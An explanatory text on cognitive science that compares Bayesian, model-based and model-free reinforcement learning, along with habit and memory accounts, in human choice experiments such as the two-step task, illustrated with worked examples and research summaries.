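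Suppose the gambler can stay with the machine that has just lost or move to another that both processes value at 0.55. The Bayesian estimate of 0.615 favours staying, and the Q value of 0.467 favours leaving. With w = 0.4, the blended value is 0.526, so the gambler leans slightly towards leaving.

Blending values differs from the model in *Fast or Rational?*, in which a single process determines each response. A gambler who blends values makes the same compromise between the two processes on every play, while one whose responses come from a randomly selected process is Bayesian on some plays and follows reinforcement on the rest. The table compares how often each gambler would stay.

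| How the gambler decides | β = 5 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimate alone | 58% | 96% |
| Reinforcement value alone | 40% | 2% |
| Blend of the two values, w = 0.4 | 47% | 23% |
| Bayesian process on 40% of plays, reinforcement on 60% | 47% | 39% |

At β = 5, the last two gamblers make practically the same choices. They differ clearly only when choices are much less noisy. A good fit for a weighted mix is therefore weak evidence that people blend two values rather than alternate between two processes.

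### Model-free and model-based learning

The rule for Q is an example of model-free learning, because it works from past rewards and needs no knowledge of why an action led to a reward. In model-based learning, a person also learns how the environment works, such as which action leads to which situation, and computes the value of an action by thinking ahead. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, say that model-free learning takes little computation but is inflexible, since the person only looks up a stored value. When something changes, the person has to relearn that value by trial and error. A model-based learner can take the change into account at once, but needs more computation for each decision.

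Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses both methods, and that the relative uncertainty of their values determines which one controls behaviour. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task to tell the methods apart in human choices.

On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

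Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose someone picks the "pink" symbol, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick the pink symbol again, because that choice ended in a win. A model-based learner becomes more likely to switch, because the blue screen is now more attractive and the other symbol is more likely to lead there.

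Seventeen people each completed 201 trials, and their choices showed both patterns. They repeated the first choice more often after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. They also tended to repeat their first choice regardless of the outcome, a tendency called inertia.

### How researchers fit the weight

Daw and colleagues combined the two methods with a weight like the one above. The model-based value of a symbol is the average value of the screens it leads to, assuming the person will pick the better option on each:

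value of the pink symbol = 0.7 × (best option on pink) + 0.3 × (best option on blue)

Suppose that after the lucky win the best pink option is worth 0.4 and the best blue option 0.6, which gives the pink symbol a model-based value of 0.46 and the blue symbol 0.54. Suppose also that the model-free values are 0.60 for the pink symbol, which was just rewarded, and 0.45 for the blue symbol. With β = 5, a purely model-based learner chooses pink again 40% of the time and a purely model-free learner 68% of the time. Someone who gives the model-based values a weight of 0.39 chooses it again 57% of the time.

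To estimate the weight a person gives to each process, a researcher picks a set of parameters and goes through the trials in order, computing both sets of values from the outcomes the person had seen so far. The softmax rule gives the probability of each choice the person made. A search algorithm then looks for the parameters with the highest likelihood, as it does for mixture models. The full model has seven parameters, including the weight, an inertia parameter and separate learning rates for the two stages.

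The median estimated weight was 0.39 on the model-based values and 0.61 on the model-free values. Half of the estimates of the model-based weight lay between 0.29 and 0.59. The median β for first-stage choices was about 5, and blending and selection can be very hard to tell apart at that level.

The weight is easier to identify here than the rule weights in *Part-Time Bayesians* because the model gives both sets of values the same β. We can estimate from people's choices how strongly each set influences behaviour, βw for one and β(1 − w) for the other, and these two numbers determine β and w. If each method had its own noise level, the weight would again be impossible to separate from the noise. A weight of 0.39 therefore measures relative influence, not the proportion of trials on which people planned.

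The evidence for a mixture is also stronger for the group than for individuals. Across all 17 people, the combined model fitted much better than either method alone. When each person was analyzed separately, however, it fitted reliably better than pure planning for 14 people, but reliably better than model-free learning for only five. With 201 trials per person, a moderate influence of planning is easy to miss.

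Daw and colleagues also scanned participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, reflected model-based values as well as the model-free prediction errors they had expected it to follow exclusively. The model-based share was larger in people whose choices relied more on planning. They conclude that the two kinds of learning may be more integrated than two separate systems would be. This fits a blend better than it fits two processes that work independently until one produces the response.

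### Why planning is not Bayesian inference

Model-based learning and Bayesian updating are different processes in the two-step task, although both belong to the slow side of dual-process theories and researchers sometimes treat them as one. The standard model assumes that the model-based learner already knows the transition probabilities and updates the values of the second-stage options with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, just as the model-free learner does. The model-based learner then plans by combining the known probabilities with the learned values, without applying Bayes' rule or forming a posterior belief.

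Conversely, a gambler who counts wins and losses on one machine and computes (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2) is a perfect Bayesian but has nothing to plan, because each play ends with its own outcome. In Charness and Levin's urn task, the player has to both infer the state from the first ball and work out what that state implies for each urn.

In the two-step task, a person who ignores the transitions between stages looks like a reinforcement learner even if they estimate each option's value by Bayes' rule. A low weight on model-based values is therefore poor evidence about whether someone uses Bayesian updating.

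### Three doors

*Separate encoding of model based and model free valuations* (Beierholm, Anen and colleagues, 2011) directly compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian updating in an experiment with 23 people. Participants ranked three doors by how likely each was to hide money. They earned 50 cents if the money was behind their first choice, earned nothing if it was behind their second, and lost 50 cents if it was behind their third. Each of the three sessions had 40 rounds, and participants knew that the probabilities stayed the same within a session.

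The Bayesian model counts how often the money has appeared behind each door and adds one to each count. If the money has appeared 2, 2 and 6 times, the estimated probabilities are 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. The reinforcement model gives a value to each of the six possible rankings and updates only the value of the ranking the person used. It learns more slowly because it doesn't use how the other five would have done on the same trial.

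Both models matched people's choices often enough to be plausible. When one model fitted a person's choices well, the other tended to as well, so people seemed to differ more in how attentive they were than in which process they favoured. Activity in the striatum correlated with the reinforcement prediction error, while activity in the frontal cortex correlated with the Bayesian update.

Beierholm and colleagues found that people departed from both models more often when uncertainty was high. For 15 of 17 people, the Bayesian model's uncertainty was greater in rounds where they departed from it. The researchers found no brain signal for the size of the disagreement between the two models' values, and they suggest that uncertainty rather than conflict governs which process determines the choice. That would count against the version of Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's model in which people rely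 less on intuition when they detect a conflict.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. People often make noisy choices when the doors seem about equally good, so we would expect more departures under uncertainty even if only one process were at work. With so few brain scans, the study could also easily have missed a real signal. The analysis left out five people with negative fitted learning rates, who tended to avoid rankings that had just earned a reward. Excluding them makes sense for comparing the two models, but it removes the people whom neither model describes.

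### What people know about change

The two ways of learning are easier to tell apart when payoffs change abruptly and without warning. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, used a game with six options. Three blue options paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss francs, and three red ones paid 2, 0 or −2. Occasionally, the odds for all the options of one colour changed at once, and this happened four times as often for red as for blue. Participants made about 500 choices.

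A Bayesian who knows about the jumps has to ask after every surprise whether it was bad luck or a sign that the odds have changed. If a jump seems unlikely, the learning rate goes on falling as evidence accumulates. If a jump seems likely, old results lose their relevance and the learning rate shoots up. One formula that works this way is

new rate = 1 / (1 + s / old rate)

where s is the probability that no jump has occurred. Suppose the old rate is 1/12. After an unsurprising outcome with s = 0.95, the rate falls slightly to 0.081. After a startling one with s = 0.1, it rises to 0.45. A reinforcement learner with a constant rate treats the two outcomes alike.

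Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts varied how much they told people about the game. In one treatment they explained its whole structure, including the jumps, and the Bayesian model fitted the choices better than reinforcement learning. In another they explained everything except the jumps, and reinforcement learning fitted marginally better. In a third they gave only the rules of play, and the two models fitted about equally well. Few people noticed the jumps without being told about them. One participant wrote about a run of bad outcomes, "I tried to be rational and stay since it was the good one."

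Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2015), in *Learning About Unstable, Publicly Unobservable Payoffs*, framed a similar problem as a series of investments whose payoffs people could see only if they had invested. Participants overwhelmingly learned in a Bayesian way, but stopped doing so when the experimenters no longer nudged them to pay attention to shifts in the odds. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts ask who in a financial market would have an incentive to nudge investors this way.

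The results resemble those of Hügelschäfer and Achtziger, whose participants chose more in line with Bayes' rule after adopting the goal of analysing the feedback. But the instructions in the six-option game gave participants a fact they had lacked as well as a reason to concentrate. Reinforcement would have favoured leaving after several losses, so the participant who stayed was not obviously following it. The comment sounds more like that of a Bayesian who assumed that the odds were fixed and put the losses down to chance. None of the four models that Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts fitted represents such a person, so a poor fit for their Bayesian model may mean that people misunderstood how the game worked rather than that they stopped updating.

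Practice could also have affected the results. Participants in the treatment with the least information could return for the other two, so some of those who knew about the jumps had probably played before. This is less of a concern because the researchers had already found the same Bayesian advantage in an earlier experiment with 62 fully informed people.

### Win-stay, lose-shift alongside learned values

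A person might also combine learned values with the simplest form of reinforcement. Worthy and Maddox (2014) modeled this in *A Comparison Model of Reinforcement-Learning and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift Decision-Making Processes*. The win-stay, lose-shift part of their model calculates the probability of staying or shifting from recent outcomes alone, and the other part calculates a value for every option from the whole history of rewards. They used learning equations that the psychologist William Estes published in 1950 to improve the fit of the win-stay, lose-shift part.

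When outcomes are points rather than wins or losses, researchers have to decide what counts as a win. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* says the usual definition compares each outcome with the previous one. If a gambler wins 60 points and then 55 from one machine, the second outcome counts as a loss, even if the other machine has never given more than 20. Win-stay, lose-shift then favours switching machines, whereas a learned value of around 55 favours staying. A model that combines win-stay, lose-shift with learned values can therefore have conflicting parts, even though neither part involves beliefs.

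Researchers who leave out these simple habits may mistake them for more sophisticated behavior. A gambler who leaves a machine after an unusually bad result and tries one they have rarely played might be following lose-shift, or might be deliberately exploring, choosing an option in order to learn about it. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts found that people tended to avoid options whose odds they knew little about, though in theory these are the most useful to explore. Other experiments have found both people who seek out such options and people who avoid them, so an average preference near zero can hide both tendencies. People also seem to rely more on repetition and win-stay, lose-shift when they are unsure of the payoffs.

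How people update their beliefs may depend as much on the task as on the person. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* reports on 120 people who did three reasoning tasks and three bandit tasks, in which people choose between options with unknown payoffs. In two of the bandit tasks, many people relied more on their prior beliefs when they were uncertain and more on new evidence when they were confident. Under Bayes' rule, they should do the opposite, because a belief based on three plays should change more in response to new evidence than one based on a hundred.

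### Fitting choices and response times together

The softmax rule does not predict how long a decision takes. Fontanesi and colleagues replaced it with a drift-diffusion model, so the learned values determine both the choice and the response time. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani later included the reward-learning data from that study in their reanalysis of 31 experiments.

In their task, 32 people learned about four options that gave an average of 36, 40, 50 and 54 points. On each trial people chose between two of them and then saw how many points each had given. The choice was harder for pairs whose averages differed by 4 points than for pairs whose averages differed by 14. People became faster and more accurate as they learned. They were also faster when both options were good than when both were poor.

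In the simplest version of the joint model, the drift on each trial is proportional to the difference between the two learned values:

drift = c × (Q₁ − Q₂)

If the accumulation starts midway between the boundaries, the probability of choosing option 1 follows the softmax rule exactly, with β equal to c times the distance between the boundaries. Bian, Guo and Wang (2025) point out in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* that this gives β a new meaning. A person whose choices look precise may have a good sense of the values, or may just wait for more evidence before deciding.

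Suppose the boundaries are 1.5 apart, the noise is 1 and c is 3.2. Early in learning, when the values differ by 0.1, the person is right 62% of the time and takes 0.55 seconds to decide. Later, when the values differ by 0.5, the person is right 92% of the time and takes 0.39 seconds.

Learning complicates tests of two-process models because a single process that learns can also produce slow errors overall. At each stage of learning, its errors and correct answers take equally long. But most errors come from the early, slow trials, so if the early and late stages are equally common, errors take 0.52 seconds on average and correct answers 0.46. In the reanalysis, errors were slow in alignment, as the two-process model predicts, but learning alone could have had the same effect. Comparing errors and correct answers from the same stage of learning would help separate the two explanations.

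### Accumulators that race

In one experiment in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* (Miletić et al., 2021), 55 people learned which option was better in each of four pairs. The diffusion version of the joint model described the growth in their accuracy well, but it predicted response times that were much too variable, with too many very slow responses.

They replaced the single accumulator with a race. Each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. In the version that fitted best, the speed of each accumulator is

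speed of option 1 = urgency + a × (Q₁ − Q₂) + b × (Q₁ + Q₂)

Urgency is a constant push to decide, whatever the options are worth. The difference between the options' values makes the better one more likely to win. The sum of the values speeds up both accumulators, which explains why people choose faster between two good options. Fontanesi and colleagues attributed the same effect to a lower threshold for attractive pairs, which would require people to recognise a pair and adjust their caution before deciding.

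The race model improves on the diffusion model, but much of the diffusion model's failure came from its simplicity. On a measure that penalises complexity and is lower for better models, the simple diffusion model scored 7,673 and the race model 4,577. Adding three parameters for random variation between trials lowered the diffusion model's score to 4,844, closing most of the gap. The race model also extends naturally to three or more options.

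None of these joint models includes a Bayesian learner alongside the reinforcement learner. Adding one would help test whether people blend the two values or let one process determine the response, which choices alone cannot show. If people blend the values into a single drift, and accumulation starts midway between the two response boundaries, errors on any given trial should take as long as correct answers, even when the two processes favor different responses. If one process determines the response and reinforcement is the faster of the two, errors should be faster than correct answers when the processes conflict.

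### Moving in and out of learning

Bian and colleagues add a different kind of second process. In their model, a person is either engaged or lapsed on each trial. An engaged person decides as in the joint model of learning and diffusion. For a lapsed person, the drift is zero and the starting point is in the middle, so both choices are equally likely. Switches between the two states follow a hidden Markov model.

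They applied the model to a task from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. Over 200 trials, participants saw cartoon faces with a slightly shorter or longer mouth and had to say which it was. Correct answers for the short mouth earned money more often. People with depression were engaged less often than healthy participants and took longer to decide when they were engaged. Measures of brain activity were related to how people decided in the engaged state but not in the lapsed state.

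Response times help here for the same reason they could help tell Anna from Ben in the previous section. But guesses are fast in this model only if the threshold is lower in the lapsed state. Without drift, only noise can move the evidence to a boundary, which takes longer on average than with drift if the boundaries are the same distance apart.

The model assumes that people keep learning from rewards during lapses. If a distracted person does not take in the outcome, the model will have the wrong values when they re-engage, and some of their reasonable choices will look like mistakes.

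### Does planning pay?

If planning takes effort, people should plan only when it increases their rewards. Kool and colleagues tested whether it does in the two-step task by simulating players whose weight on planning ranged from 0 to 1. They averaged the results for each combination of learning rate and β over 1,000 sets of drifting rewards. Players who planned more earned no more than the others at any learning rate or β, and the same was largely true in later variants of the task.

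Part of the reason is that good planning has little effect on the result. Suppose the best option pays 65% of the time on the pink screen and 50% on the blue. A planner who picks the pink symbol wins with probability 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.605, and someone who picks the blue symbol wins with probability 0.545. The 15-point difference between the screens becomes a 6-point difference between the symbols. The payoffs are also noisy and always changing, so the planner often does not know which screen is better.

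Kool and colleagues then designed a version in which planning does earn more reward, and people relied on it more without being told to. The median weight of 0.39 in the original task may therefore reflect the rewards for planning more than people's ability to plan. This also fits the idea in Caplin and Martin's model that people decide whether deliberation is worth the effort.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised a more basic objection in 2020. They found that people who received more detailed instructions for the two-step task made mostly model-based choices, with little sign of model-free learning. They also showed that a purely model-based learner who misunderstands the task can appear to use both kinds of learning. For example, someone might believe that a symbol's position on the screen affects where it leads. Fitting the standard model to that person's choices would wrongly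 suggest that they were partly model-free.

Some evidence suggests that model-free learning does not come only from misunderstanding the task. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* addresses a related objection, that people who appear model-free may instead be planning over whole sequences of actions, such as "pink symbol, then left option", and repeating a sequence that was rewarded. In a variant of the two-step task designed to rule out this explanation, people still showed model-free learning. They also planned over sequences, so the study suggests that people have at least two kinds of habit.

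### Memory in place of reinforcement

Rewards can also influence choices through memory. Someone who remembers that a machine paid last time can return to it without having gradually learned its value. In Miletić and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 55 people made no errors in the first block of trials with the easiest pair, which gradual learning cannot explain. Miletić and colleagues suggest that working memory may have helped, since there were only a few pairs to remember and the feedback for the easiest pair was fairly reliable.

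Evans and Stanovich define deliberate processing by its reliance on working memory. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports a correlation of 0.41 between working-memory capacity and model-based control, or planning, in the two-step task. But if working memory also produces some of the choices that look like reinforcement learning, a choice that follows a win may be deliberate. An experimenter who counts every such choice as intuitive would then overestimate the role of intuition.

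Collins and Frank (2018) used EEG to measure reinforcement learning and working memory separately on each trial. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Anne Collins replaced reinforcement learning in her account with a combination of working memory and habit.

Habit in this sense is closer to inertia than to reinforcement. A simple version would be

H ← H + α(c − H)

where c is 1 if the person has just chosen the option and 0 if not. The reward does not appear in the formula. Even so, the habit will usually be strongest for options that pay well, because memory leads the person to choose them more often. The difference shows after a loss. If H and Q both stand at 0.667 and α is 0.3, a loss lowers Q to 0.467, but H rises to 0.767, because the person has just chosen the machine once more.

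A much larger experiment also suggests that the standard learning rules leave out something about memory. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, analysed more than 600,000 choices by 862 people, who chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. The researchers fitted each model to most of the participants and then used it to predict the choices of participants left out of the fitting.

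| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best reinforcement model, with forgetting and inertia | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with a neural network in place of each equation | 60.8% |
| General neural network with its own memory | 68.3% |

The middle two rows are the most informative. Eckstein and colleagues used neural networks to find the best formula for updating a value from the last reward and the old value. The result was close to the Rescorla–Wagner rule and predicted choices no better. The rule is limited because it reduces everything that has happened with an option to one number. They conclude that people's choices depend on flexible memories that the standard models leave out.

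This result neither favours Bayesian updating nor rules it out. The network that updated the values could use only the last reward and the old value, so it could not track how certain each estimate was and adjust the learning rate accordingly, as a Bayesian learner does. A fair comparison would include a Bayesian model of drifting payoffs. The share of the gap between 60.8% and 68.3% that it closed would show how much of the missing memory it could supply.

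### Habits as a short description of behaviour

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, offer a reason why people might have a habit system at all. In their model, one neural network makes the decisions and a simpler one predicts what the first will do. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

reward − λ × (complexity of the habit + departure of behaviour from the habit)

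The simpler network comes to represent what the person does most often, and the deciding network overrides it only when the extra reward is large enough to justify it. Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model to travel to one goal often and another rarely. When they then disabled the deciding network, the model went to the common goal whatever its instructions were. Trained on the Stroop task, the model also reproduced the human pattern of response times, because departures from habit were largest when the task was to name the colour of a word that spelled a different colour.

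*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a later presentation of the theory, describes a habit network that learns from the actions the decision network favours, not directly from their rewards. It resembles the practice-based habit described above. Deliberate choices gradually become automatic, much as in Rahimian and Jadbabaie's model of people who reuse their first Bayesian inference.

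Habits that ignore rewards cannot account for all the errors in the urn experiments. When Charness and colleagues removed the win signal, errors after a winning colour halved, whereas someone following a pure habit would have been just as likely to return to the left urn. The errors must therefore depend partly on the win itself, whether through a gradually learned value, a memory of the last outcome or a feeling of success.
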